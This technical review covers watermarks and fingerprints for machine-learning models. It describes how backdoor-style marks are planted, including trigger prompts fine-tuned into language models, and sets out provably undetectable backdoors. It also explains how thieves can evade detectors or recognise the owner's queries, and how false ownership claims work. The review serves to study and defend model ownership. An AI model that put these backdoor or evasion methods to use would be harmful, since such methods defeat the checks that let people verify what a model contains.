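Some watermarks leave less for a copy to learn. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, describes one that does not change the probability of any individual token. A language model normally picks its next token at random according to the probabilities. It can do this by adding random noise to the logarithm of each probability and picking the highest total. If "big" has a probability of 0.6 and "large" 0.4, the logarithms are −0.51 and −0.92. With noise of 0.2 and 1.1, the totals are −0.31 and 0.18, so the model writes "large". Mistral computes the noise from a secret key and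 the preceding tokens, so anyone with the key can check whether the tokens in a text tend to have unusually high noise. On passages of 256 tokens, the detector found 91 to 95 per cent of marked texts at a target false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

With only one key, the same preceding tokens would always produce the same noise, and a student could learn the resulting preferences. Mistral keeps several sets of keys and secretly picks one for each request so that answers to repeated prompts vary. The preferences should then largely cancel out in training data drawn from many requests, which probably makes the mark less radioactive. The detection rates are for text taken directly from the marked model, so they don't apply to a student's output.

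Anthropic's mark for Claude's text, announced earlier in 2026, likewise identifies text. If an owner found clear traces of such a mark in a rival's model, this would suggest that the rival trained on marked text, but it would not prove that the model belongs to the owner or contains any of the owner's parameters. The rival may have obtained the text by querying the service on a large scale, or it may have collected web pages where customers had published the text, which doesn't require an account.

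## Whether a suspect can detect the mark or the owner's queries

A thief who learns that a stolen model is marked can look for a suitable removal attack, or leave the mark in place and interfere with the owner's test. The 2017 security requirement covers the mark in the model but not the owner's queries.

An owner who finds a suspicious photograph online can download it and run the detector without alerting whoever posted it. To test a model behind an API, however, the owner has to send every key input to the suspect's machine, where the suspect can store it, refuse it or answer it differently.

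### How detectors look for planted behaviour

Many black-box marks are backdoors, so software that finds harmful backdoors can find marks too. One kind of detector searches for a trigger, a single pattern that makes the model treat a set of ordinary images alike when added to them. A large enough pattern will do this to any model, but a very small one suggests that somebody trained the model to respond to it. DECREE applies this idea to encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers (a representation) on which others can build classifiers. It flags an encoder if the pattern it finds is smaller than 10 per cent of the maximum possible size.

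MM-BD instead measures how far each class's score can rise above the others, and it flags the classifier if one class stands out. Marked inputs may also form a tight cluster inside the network. In *ArmSSL*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined encoders with two earlier marks, SSLGuard and SSL-WM. The representations of marked inputs had a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.85 for ordinary images of one class.

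Jiang and colleagues ran the detectors on 64 marked and 64 unmarked models for each mark. DECREE detected every encoder marked with SSLGuard or SSL-WM, with one false alarm for each mark. MM-BD detected every classifier built on an SSL-WM encoder. For ArmSSL, the mark that Jiang and colleagues designed, DECREE detected only 8 of 64 and MM-BD at most 4.

Both detectors look for one pattern or one favoured class. A key of unrelated abstract images with random labels has neither, so it is probably harder for them to find.

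### Marks that no efficient algorithm can detect

A mark that evades two detectors may still be visible to a third. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for backdoors that evade every efficient detector. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier with a backdoor that lets anyone with the secret key get an application approved by changing a few of its digits. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm with a realistic running time can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one.

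For observers with black-box access, the proof covers any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. Signing a message requires a secret key, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company adds a signature check to the classifier, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier reverses its answer, and otherwise it answers as before. An observer would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and modified classifiers differ.

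A watermark based on digital signatures would let the owner sign new key inputs for every check, and a suspect who had seen thousands of them still could not produce another validly signed input. But the proof does not guarantee that the signature check is hidden from someone who has the model's parameters. A thief could delete the check or use the public key to recognise the owner's queries.

For observers with white-box access, the proofs cover only certain networks with one hidden layer. One type gives the answer

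h(x) = sign(Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(g<sub>i</sub> · x + b<sub>i</sub>))).

The developer draws g<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> at random and trains only the weights w<sub>i</sub>. To plant the backdoor, the company draws the g<sub>i</sub> from a distribution that looks normal but contains a hidden direction. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Detecting the backdoor is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which cryptographers assume is infeasible.

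These white-box proofs do not cover deep networks trained in the usual way. Most watermarks work through backdoors planted with training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues think such backdoors would probably fail the white-box definition, because statistical methods already find some of them.

Suppose an owner uses labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule, such as responding to any image with a certain kind of patch. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that anyone with the model's parameters and equally many labelled examples can learn the rule the same way the training procedure did. The theorem covers reconstructing the rule but not noticing that one exists, and it does not apply to a key that the model has merely memorised. When Kaneko used a rule that was too hard to learn, language models could tell their own training examples apart with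 82 to 87 per cent accuracy but did no better than chance on new ones.

### Removing a mark without finding it

A thief may be able to remove even an undetectable mark, since methods such as fine-tuning and extraction do not require finding it first. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that for some tasks a defender can remove every backdoor without detecting any. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

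The method builds on an old way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of questions. To compute 47 + 25, the user draws a random number, say 60, and asks three questions:

- 47 + 60 = 7
- 25 − 60 = 65
- 7 + 65 = 72

Each question is random, so all three answers are right at least 55 per cent of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result. This works even if somebody has rigged the program to get 47 + 25 wrong, because the user almost never asks that question.

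A backdoored model is likewise right on most inputs and wrong on a few chosen ones. If the correct answers for a task are close to a linear or polynomial function, the defender can calculate the answer for one input from the model's answers to other, random inputs. For another class of tasks, including those a shallow decision tree can solve, the defender can produce an entire clean model. Neither method requires access to the backdoored model's parameters.

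A thief could put such a procedure in front of a stolen model so that the owner's key inputs would get ordinary answers. But the proofs do not cover tasks such as recognising photographs, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

### Services that recognise or outvote the key

*Have You Stolen My Model?* (Hitaj and Mancini, 2018) showed two ways for a service to evade Adi and colleagues' test without removing the mark. In one, the thief steals several models for the same task from different owners and returns their most common answer. The models agree on ordinary images, but only one has learned any given key, so the others can outvote it when the owner tests for that key.

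When a service used seven digit classifiers, each marked with ten abstract images, owners got about 25.5 per cent of their expected answers. When it used three, they got 34 per cent, which is roughly what one would expect if the three models usually give different answers and the service picks one at random.

Hitaj and Mancini consider these shares too low to prove ownership, which is true for ten images because an unrelated classifier has about a 7 per cent chance of matching three or more random labels. But if the share stayed the same with 100 images, the owner would have about 25 matches, and an unrelated classifier would match that many less than once in 70,000 tests. The owner of one of three models would have 34 matches, which an unrelated classifier has about a one in 14 billion chance of reaching. The test can therefore still work against voting, but the owner needs a longer key.

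In the other attack, the thief needs only one stolen model. A small additional network uses the model's internal features to separate photographs from abstract images, and the service gives random labels to any image the network classifies as abstract. Each pass through the training data took less than two seconds on an ordinary laptop. The detectors were 93 to 96 per cent accurate for five well-known ImageNet networks.

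The detector's errors also cause problems for the thief. If they fall equally on both kinds of image, the service gives random answers to 4 to 7 per cent of its customers' ordinary photographs, and about the same share of the key gets past the detector. With 1,000 classes, even four matches out of 100 random labels would occur by chance only about four times in a million. A better detector would reduce both problems.

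Abstract images are easy to recognise as the owner's queries because customers have little reason to send them. A service that identifies animals mostly receives pictures of animals, and it loses nothing by mislabelling a picture of coloured swirls. Photographs with a stamped patch or text look more ordinary, but the same stamp recurs across the owner's queries, so a server can find it by comparing them. Frontier stitching's key images can also be recognised, because the strong alterations it needs make them visibly noisy.

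### Key images made by compression

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComMark*, make key images that look like ordinary ones by applying the main steps of JPEG compression:

1. The owner separates brightness from colour and divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels.
2. A discrete cosine transform expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Each pattern has a strength F.
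3. The owner rounds each strength to a multiple of a step Q, so that F becomes round(F/Q) × Q. If Q is 12, a strength of 17 becomes 12 and a strength of 5 becomes 0. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, so more fine detail disappears.
4. The owner reverses the transform to get an image again.

The owner gives all compressed images the same target label and trains the model on them and the ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, the marked model gave the target label to all key images, while an unmarked model gave it to 9.5 per cent of them. Accuracy fell from 89.8 to 88.1 per cent.

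Yang and colleagues measure how similar a key image is to its original in three ways. PSNR is 10 log<sub>10</sub>(255<sup>2</sup>/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference between pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. ComMark's value of 42.9 corresponds to a typical pixel difference of less than 2. SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares features inside a neural network. Identical images score 1 on SSIM and 0 on LPIPS. The last column gives the share of key images flagged by the local outlier factor, a standard method for finding unusual data.

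| CIFAR-10 key | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 10.9 | 0.022 | 0.614 | 0% |
| Text written over images | 26.5 | 0.990 | 0.042 | 10.0% |
| ComMark | 42.9 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0% |
| Margin-based mark (unaltered images) | Identical | 1 | 0 | 9.8% |

The similarity scores show that people would not notice the compression. But a server doesn't have the originals, so it has to compare the owner's queries with other customers' images. The outlier test doesn't show whether a server could tell them apart, because it flagged 10.2 per cent of ordinary images but none of the abstract images, which Hitaj and Mancini's small networks recognised easily.

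A server operator who knows the method could check whether the wave strengths cluster at multiples of the rounding steps. Whether this identifies the owner depends on what other customers send, because ordinary JPEG compression is almost the same as the trigger. If many customers send JPEG files of similar quality, the owner's queries are harder to distinguish, but those customers' images may also trigger the mark and get the wrong label. The mark does less harm when few customers send such files, but the owner's queries are then easier to detect. Yang and colleagues tested other kinds of processing for accidental triggering, including the JPEG2000 and WebP formats, and found rates of up to 19 per cent.

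The mark withstands processing that a server applies to every incoming image. After each of ten kinds of processing, including blurring, cropping and added noise, the CIFAR-10 model still gave at least 88.6 per cent of the expected answers. Yang and colleagues had included the same kinds of processing in training, and without this the share after WebP compression was only 55.8 per cent.

The other robustness results are harder to interpret. The mark survived at 98.1 per cent after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning changed only the last layer. Extracted CIFAR-10 copies gave 85 to 99 per cent of the expected answers, but their accuracy was only 40 to 72 per cent. One copy of a traffic-sign model matched the whole key with an accuracy of 3.7 per cent, but so would a model that gives every image the target label.

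### Marks that show in probabilities

StealthMark, a method by Yu and colleagues for models that outline organs or tumours, hides the mark in the model's output instead of the query. Its triggers are visible patches, text, noise or black edges. When a query contains one, the model raises the probabilities of background pixels from about 0 to 0.05, or lowers those of foreground pixels from about 1 to 0.85. Neither change crosses the threshold that determines the outline. The owner trains a simple classifier to recognise these changes.

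A smaller change is harder for a suspect to notice but also harder for the owner to detect. In a test on heart ultrasound images, the owner recognised 99.5 per cent of triggered answers when the background probability was 0.05, but 72 per cent at 0.01 and 51 per cent at 0.001. A server that rounds low probabilities to zero could defeat even the larger change without knowing about the mark.

Medical images often contain black edges and text, which helps to hide the queries. But Yu and colleagues found that 43 to 56 per cent of ordinary colonoscopy images triggered black-edge marks. As with ComMark, a trigger that resembles normal data is more likely to occur by accident. The harm is smaller here because the outline stays nearly the same.

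ArmSSL watermarks encoders. A thief may build a classifier for an unknown task on the stolen encoder, so the owner cannot choose an expected label in advance. Instead, the owner checks whether the classifier answers differently for an image and a copy marked with a trigger. For CIFAR-10, the owner selects 200 images that the encoder represents similarly and marks a copy of each. Training makes the representation of each marked copy perpendicular to that of its original and moves it towards those of other ordinary images. This spreads the marked copies out, so the detectors rarely find a cluster.

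To check a suspect, the owner sends both images of each pair and compares the classifier's confidence. Let d<sub>i</sub> be the drop in confidence from the clean image to the marked one in pair i. With n pairs, an average drop d̄ and a standard deviation s, the paired t-test calculates

t = (d̄ − τ) / (s/√n),

where τ is the drop that the owner attributes to normal variation, set at 0.15 or 0.2. For example, with 20 pairs, an average drop of 0.35, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a τ of 0.15, t is about 3. If the true average drop were only 0.15, a value this high would occur about 0.4 per cent of the time.

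With 20 pairs, the reported probabilities ranged from about one in eight million to 1.8 per cent, depending on the classifier's task. With 200 pairs, all were below 10<sup>−16</sup>. As with longer frontier stitching keys, using more pairs does not protect an independent classifier that happens to be sensitive to the trigger. Jiang and colleagues found no false accusations among 64 independently trained encoders, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.6 per cent.

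ArmSSL and StealthMark need a service that returns probabilities, while ComMark needs only labels. ArmSSL also requires the owner to send each image twice, once with the trigger and once without. A suspect who stores the queries can look for near-identical images and subtract one from the other to find the trigger. The owner can make this harder by sending the two versions weeks apart and from different accounts.

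A suspect who finds the pairs can use them to attack the mark. Jiang and colleagues tested an attacker who had the pairs, the trigger, the full embedding method and some of the original training data. The attacker removed the mark on two tasks, but accuracy dropped by 20 per cent. On the other tasks, the attack brought the test close to its 5 per cent limit.

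## False ownership claims against independent models

A dishonest accuser can use an ownership test to claim a model that nobody stole. The 2017 requirements assume that the owner is honest. Liu and colleagues drop that assumption and study what an accuser can achieve by choosing the key inputs freely.

As in the procedure outlined at the start, Liu and colleagues' judge compares both models' answers with the key and checks the accuser's dated commitment. Most of the schemes they survey don't require such a commitment, but they add one to every scheme, which makes their own attack harder.

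### Committing before the suspect model exists

The simplest way to make a false ownership claim is to inspect a finished model and choose a key that it already matches. *MeMark* (2026), which presents a watermark for spiking neural networks (networks whose units communicate in pulses), reports a test of this on a model whose weights were not changed. A key generated without inspecting the model matched 16 of 32 bits in its outputs, as expected by chance, while a key chosen to fit the model's existing tendencies matched all 32.

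Dated commitments defeat this kind of forgery. The forger needs to see the model first, and a careful developer commits to a model before releasing it. In the attack by Liu and colleagues, the accuser commits first:

1. The accuser trains a model for a common task and prepares a key that most other good models for the task will match too.
2. The accuser commits to the model and the key, then waits.
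3. A competitor independently trains and releases a model for the same task.
4. The accuser claims the competitor's model. The commitment is genuine and older than any the competitor can show.

The accuser needs data similar to the competitor's training data, but doesn't need access to the competitor's model or knowledge of its structure. Liu and colleagues concede that the data requirement may rule out false claims on valuable models trained on rare or private data.

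The attack works because adversarial examples often transfer. Models trained on similar data make similar mistakes, so one altered image can cause many of them to give the same wrong label. An honest owner wants a key whose wrong answers come only from the marked model, but a dishonest accuser looks for these shared errors. The accuser's key also passes the check for wrong labels in Adi and colleagues' scheme, because its labels are in fact wrong.

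Calculations of the false-claim risk can easily leave out claimants who choose images that many models label the same way. Yang and colleagues conclude that a key made up by someone else has a negligible chance of matching a model marked with *DeepTracer*. They assume that, with K classes, each input gets the expected label with probability at most 1/K. That is plausible for randomly generated images, but not for images chosen this way.

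### Easy keys for frontier stitching

An accuser can make a false claim under frontier stitching without misleading images. The expected answers are the correct ones, so a key of ordinary, easy images matches every accurate model, whereas an honestly made key wrongly implicates mainly competitors that handle altered images unusually well. An independent digit classifier with 99 per cent accuracy has about one mismatch on 100 ordinary digits, and the test allows 41.

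A judge cannot require a key to have wrong labels, because honest keys for this scheme have correct ones. The judge could ask for the original, unmarked model and check that it misclassifies half of the key images, as the method requires. But the accuser supplies that model, and could train one that misclassifies the chosen images.

Liu and colleagues make this argument about frontier stitching and *BlackMarks* in a single sentence without testing either method, though an experiment is hardly necessary for frontier stitching.

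### Attacks on six schemes

The survey covers eleven watermarks and five fingerprints. Liu and colleagues attacked six of the sixteen, although their introduction lists only five:

- the scheme of Adi and colleagues
- the entangled watermark
- DAWN
- a "blind" watermark by Zheng Li and others, whose key images look almost the same as ordinary ones
- a fingerprint by Nils Lukas and others, made of adversarial examples meant to transfer only to copies
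- dataset inference, which tests whether a suspect model was trained on the owner's data

In the tests on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes from ImageNet, the accuser and the suspect used different network structures and trained them on separate parts of the training images. The third target was Amazon's Rekognition service, which recognises features of faces. The accuser knew neither its structure nor its training data, and prepared the key with a separate model trained on CelebA, a public set of faces. Each key had 100 images with slight alterations that left the content clearly recognisable.

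Whether a claim succeeds depends on the judge's threshold. Liu and colleagues consider three ways of setting it:

- **Independent:** The judge trains several independent models and takes the highest share of the key that any of them matches. This gives a low threshold, which catches more thieves but exposes innocent developers.
- **Extracted:** The judge makes several copies of the owner's model and takes the lowest share that any copy matches. This gives a high threshold, which protects innocent developers but lets a thief escape by weakening the mark a little.
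- **Mixed:** The judge takes the average over both groups. Liu and colleagues consider this the most sensible choice in practice.

Liu and colleagues made the "extracted" copies in these experiments by fine-tuning the owner's network on its own answers, so the copies stayed very close to the original and the threshold was especially high. Copies trained from scratch would usually match less of the key, which would lower the threshold and make false claims easier.

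The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in per cent, for a suspect whose structure and data both differed from the accuser's:

| Scheme | Independent threshold | Mixed threshold | Extracted threshold | Share of the false key that the innocent model matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| Entangled watermark | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Blind watermark | 23.0 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
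| DAWN | 1.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Fingerprint by Lukas and others | 28.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |

Every false claim succeeded at the mixed threshold. According to the paper's figures, both DAWN and the blind watermark withstood the attack at the extracted threshold in this setting, although the text lists the blind watermark as the only scheme that did. The blind watermark's threshold of 100 per cent offers no real protection, since a thief could evade it by changing a single answer.

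Raising the threshold would not fix the scheme of Adi and colleagues. The innocent model matched 94 per cent of the false key, while one of the real copies matched only 48 per cent of an honest one. Any threshold high enough to avoid flagging the innocent model would also miss that copy.

Rekognition gave the expected wrong answer to about 68 of the 100 images, enough to exceed all three thresholds for every scheme in the table. This is less impressive because the face task has only two labels, so random guessing would match half of the key, which is already above the mixed threshold for four of the five schemes. The entangled watermark's test failed even when used honestly, since copies matched 2.0 per cent of the key and independent models matched 3.7 per cent.

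The result for dataset inference is clearer. On a scale from 0 to 100, Rekognition scored 0 with an honest key, indicating no overlap with the accuser's training data, and 99.9 with the manipulated key. On CIFAR-10, however, dataset inference was unreliable even without an attack, since independent models scored up to 90 with an honest key.

False claims take little computing time to prepare. The CIFAR-10 keys took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, plus about three hours to train ten further models to help find images that affect many models. The accuser's own model can also be less accurate than the one being claimed. A model with 75 per cent accuracy was enough to claim ownership of a model with 86.3 per cent accuracy under every scheme's mixed threshold.

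All these tasks had at most ten classes. Liu and colleagues noticed that different models often gave different wrong labels to the same altered ImageNet image, which weakened the attack. This disagreement could matter more for a task with 1,000 classes.

### Letting the judge test or make the key

A judge can test the key on independent models before testing the suspect model. Liu and colleagues suggest rejecting a key that flags all of these models as stolen, but this rule is too lenient. If a forged key flags 90 per cent of independent models, and the results are independent of one another, it flags all ten of the judge's models only 35 per cent of the time, so it usually passes. Rejecting a key that flags even one model would be too strict, because a genuine key with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent flags at least one of ten models 40 per cent of the time. If the judge rejected keys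 that flag three or more of the ten, about 1 per cent of such genuine keys would fail and almost no forged key of this kind would pass.

The judge must train the ten models, which is easy for CIFAR-10 but very expensive for a large language model. An accuser who can file many claims could also learn how the judge's models behave and prepare a key that matches other models but not those. Liu and colleagues therefore want the judge to limit the number of claims or charge for them. The check also depends on dated commitments. Without them, the accuser can fit the key to the suspect model alone, and the judge's models will not match it. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

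Alternatively, the judge can choose the key. For a scheme like Adi and colleagues', the judge would give each owner a set of images and labels to embed. Every owner would then have to deal with the judge before releasing a model, although few models end up in a dispute. Fingerprints avoid this step because the judge can generate one from the committed model once a dispute arises. *iSeal* (2025), on ownership checks for language models, also has the judge assign the queries and responses. DAWN cannot let the judge choose the key because its key comes from customers' queries. Customers could sign their queries so that the accuser can't alter them later, but an accuser could get around this by colluding with a customer.

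Choi and colleagues' hash chain restricts the accuser without involving the judge in advance. The judge regenerates all the trigger images from the owner's seed, so the accuser cannot replace them with images adjusted to mislead other models. The accuser can still try many seeds and signature variants before committing, and keep a combination that several independent models happen to match. The judge could prevent this by contributing a random number to the seed.

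An accuser can also register many keys and use whichever one matches the model, a problem that *MeMark* acknowledges. If each key has a one-in-a-million chance of matching an independent model, 10,000 keys give about a 1 per cent chance of a match. The judge therefore needs to know how many keys the accuser has registered, including the unused ones. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) adds that using several keys strengthens a claim only if the rule for combining them was fixed beforehand, and that multiplying their false-positive rates is valid only under suitable independence conditions.

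### Fingerprints with a registered target

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to fingerprints that measure how similarly two models respond to a set of inputs. The accuser registers unusually easy images, which all good models classify correctly and with high confidence, so that independent models look alike. For a method called ModelDiff, tested on pictures of dogs, the average distance between the accuser's model and independent ones fell from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies had an average distance of 0.108, so independent models were now closer to the accuser's model, on average, than copies were. Another method, Zest, was somewhat more resistant, as independent models moved closer but stayed farther away than the average copy.

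Shao and colleagues attribute false ownership claims to the lack of a fixed target, which lets any answers that two models happen to share serve as a fingerprint. In their scheme, the owner first chooses a 256-bit pattern, such as a small logo, and alters the test images until the owner's model reproduces the pattern in its responses. The owner then registers the model, altered images and pattern together, with a timestamp. A suspect model counts as a copy if at most 31.6 per cent of the bits in its responses differ from the pattern. Random bits would pass this test less than once in a billion tries.

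In experiments by Shao and colleagues, all 48 copies passed the test, and none of the 144 comparisons with independent models produced a false alarm. They also let the accuser optimise the images for independent models, and those models still failed the test. This is good evidence, but the designers devised the attack themselves and acknowledge that they have no formal proof. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to random images, not to images that an accuser has selected.

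The margin is also smaller when a service returns only labels. Independent models then got 37 to 40 per cent of the bits wrong on average, rather than the 50 per cent expected by chance, so the calculation that assumes random bits no longer applies. The method also needs a trusted registry, which doesn't exist yet. Shao and colleagues propose that intellectual property offices or AI regulators run one.

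### Proof of correct generation and defences for suspects

Verifiable computation lets someone prove that a program ran correctly without the checker rerunning it. An accuser could use it to prove that the key came from the prescribed procedure. For watermarks, this would not prevent false claims, because the procedure starts with trigger images that the owner chooses freely. An accuser could choose misleading images and then truthfully prove that every later step followed the rules. For fingerprints, the proof would work, but it would also have to cover the model's training, which the accuser could otherwise manipulate. Liu and colleagues think this would take far too much computation.

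Later work tries to make evidence about training easier to check or harder to forge. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a record of a training run that anyone can check with little computation, even if the trainer is dishonest. Its protection against forgery is probabilistic and depends on how much computation goes into the proof. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* presents a scheme that resisted attacks that had broken earlier schemes. Such records don't show that an accuser chose the trigger images honestly. They may be more useful to an innocent suspect, who could use one to show that its model did not start from the accuser's parameters.

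A suspect can also use adversarial training to make a model harder to mislead. In a test on CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of a false key that the innocent model matched from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, which is still above the mixed threshold of 29.0 per cent for Adi and colleagues' scheme. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as usual. Under frontier stitching, adversarial training makes an innocent model look more like a copy, because the model classifies more of the altered images correctly.

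### What a court needs beyond a match

Scientific evidence in US federal courts has to meet the Daubert criteria, which cover whether a method is testable, peer-reviewed and generally accepted, has a known error rate and follows established standards. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, applied these criteria to three text watermarks. None met more than two of the five, and the detectors missed 70 to 83 per cent of unaltered marked texts. These rates come from 30 texts per method and don't apply to watermarks in models, but an expert presenting a model watermark would also be asked about error rates. A false-positive rate measured with honestly generated keys doesn't apply to a key that the accuser designed to match many models, so the expert would also have to show how the key was generated.

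The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which advises the US federal judiciary, considered extending the reliability conditions for expert testimony to AI output presented without an expert. These conditions include sufficient data, reliable methods and reliable application of those methods to the case. In May 2026 the committee decided to study the proposal further instead of advancing it. An owner who presents a watermark test through an expert already has to meet these conditions.

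Courts have so far relied on evidence other than watermarks. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports on a dispute between Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the company Yiruike over models that turn people into animated characters. The court compared the models and found them nearly identical in structure and in the data of their convolutional layers. Yiruike submitted no evidence of substantial differences and lost under unfair competition law, not copyright law. This comparison requires the parameters of both models.

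*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, describes the evidence US plaintiffs have used before they could inspect a defendant's systems. In one case over design software, the defendant's product had the same oddities and bugs as the plaintiff's. In another, a new company showed advanced self-driving abilities ten weeks after a former executive's last day at the plaintiff's firm, and an expert called independent development in that time impossible. Matching answers to a secret key are similar to the shared bugs as evidence, provided that the accuser did not choose a key that every good model would match. A match could then help persuade a court to order disclosure of the model's parameters and development records, which are much stronger evidence.

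Proof that one model derives from another doesn't establish a legal wrong. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) argues that liability for training on another model's answers depends on how the developer gained access and on the contracts and laws that limit it. LawAI, a research institute, thinks that distillation as the leading AI companies describe it is very unlikely to support a trade secret claim under current US law, though it often breaks their terms of service. If a model was copied by extraction, the original's owner would therefore need evidence such as account records and the terms in force at the time, while the owner of a leaked model would need to show how the file got out.

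## Trigger prompts in large language models

The owner of a classifier checks for a watermark by comparing labels, but a language model returns text, which can vary even when the prompt stays the same. A company that hosts a stolen language model also has more ways to change the model's behaviour than one that hosts a stolen classifier. It can put standing instructions (a system prompt) before every customer's message, refuse some inputs and edit the output. It can also fine-tune the model, merge it with another by averaging their parameters, or quantise it, which means storing the parameters with fewer digits to save memory.

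### The five requirements in measurable terms

The owner first has to decide what counts as a match. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) compares three rules. The strictest requires the answer to begin with the expected text, a looser one lets that text appear anywhere, and the loosest requires only a keyword. A looser rule recognises more altered copies, but unrelated models are also more likely to satisfy it.

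Repeating a prompt has a similar effect. Suppose a copy gives the expected answer half the time and an unrelated model gives it 1 per cent of the time. If the owner asks five times and accepts a single match, the copy passes 97 per cent of the time and the unrelated model 5 per cent. The check also needs five times as many queries.

The five requirements then become:

| Requirement | What the owner can measure |
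|---|---|
| Loyalty | Benchmark scores before and after marking, and how often other prompts set off the secret answer by accident |
| Efficiency | Number of prompts per check, including repeats |
| Effectiveness | Share of expected answers from unrelated models |
| Robustness | Share of expected answers that remain after each change, such as a system prompt, fine-tuning, merging or quantisation |
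| Security | How easily a filter can tell the secret prompts from customers' prompts |

Unlike the 2017 definition, the last row concerns the owner's queries. A common measure of how natural a prompt looks is its log-perplexity under a small language model:

−(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>),

where x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> are the prompt's tokens. If the small model typically gives each token a probability of 1 in 50, the result is about 3.9. For a string of unrelated characters with a typical probability of 1 in 20,000, it is about 9.9.

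### Ten prompts with the same answer

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for implanting a mark, which it calls a fingerprint, in models that generate text. The owner prepares ten prompts, each containing a random string of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The expected answer is always the Japanese word for "hedgehog". The owner then fine-tunes the model on these ten examples and fifty ordinary instructions, which takes less than a minute on one graphics processor for a model with 13 billion parameters.

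In the best-known result, the mark survived fine-tuning completely in all eleven models tested, but this version's check needs some of the suspect model's parameters. When the check used only the models' answers, ten of the eleven kept between 32 and 44 per cent of the expected answers on average, and marking also lowered their benchmark scores.

Xu, Wang and colleagues improved the API version by phrasing the prompts as a dialogue and training the model only on the answers. They marked four models this way and fine-tuned each on three datasets. Eleven of the twelve resulting models gave every expected answer, and the twelfth gave 75 per cent of them. With random sampling, the average share of expected answers ranged from 87.5 to 100 per cent. Average scores on 24 benchmark tasks did not fall.

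In these tests, ordinary prompts never triggered the secret answer. Prompts with the same wording as the trigger prompts but different random strings triggered it up to 35.7 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the fine-tuning data. Someone who knows the template can therefore detect the watermark without the key. The ten matches are also not independent evidence, because a model that has learned to answer the template with "hedgehog" will match all of them.

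Whether the mark survives fine-tuning depends heavily on the data used. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) took models with this mark and fine-tuned them on French conversations. Two smaller models lost the mark entirely, and Llama-3.1-8B kept 40 per cent of it.

An owner who obtains the suspect's parameters may still need a mark. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* compares the weights of LLaMA2 7B with those of other models of the same size and structure. Three models not derived from it were at average distances of 115 to 145. Most of its derivatives were much closer, but one, a mathematics model, was at 189. A simple distance threshold would therefore either miss this derivative or wrongly flag the unrelated models.

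### Uncommon but plausible answers

Random strings make conspicuous prompts. Natural questions with random answers are less conspicuous, but they force the model to learn something it considers almost impossible, which harms its other answers. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, look for answers between the obvious and the absurd:

1. A language model writes an ordinary English sentence opening, which becomes the prompt.
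2. The owner's model lists possible next tokens in order of probability.
3. The owner sets aside the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 80 per cent.
4. The owner picks one of the next three tokens at random as the expected answer.

Suppose the prompt is "She put the kettle on the" and the model gives "stove" a probability of 60 per cent, "hob" 15, "table" 10, "fire" 6, "counter" 4 and "stand" 2. The first three words together exceed 80 per cent, so the owner picks "fire", "counter" or "stand". In practice, the chosen answers had an average probability of 1.4 per cent before marking.

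To keep the model close to its original behaviour during training, the owner repeatedly averages its parameters with those of the unmarked model and mixes in text generated by the unmarked model. The table gives results for 1,024 marks in Llama-3.1-8B. Survival is the share of expected answers that remained after fine-tuning on a common set of instructions.

| Answers | Measures to preserve behaviour | Average benchmark score | Survival |
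|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Plausible | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Plausible | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

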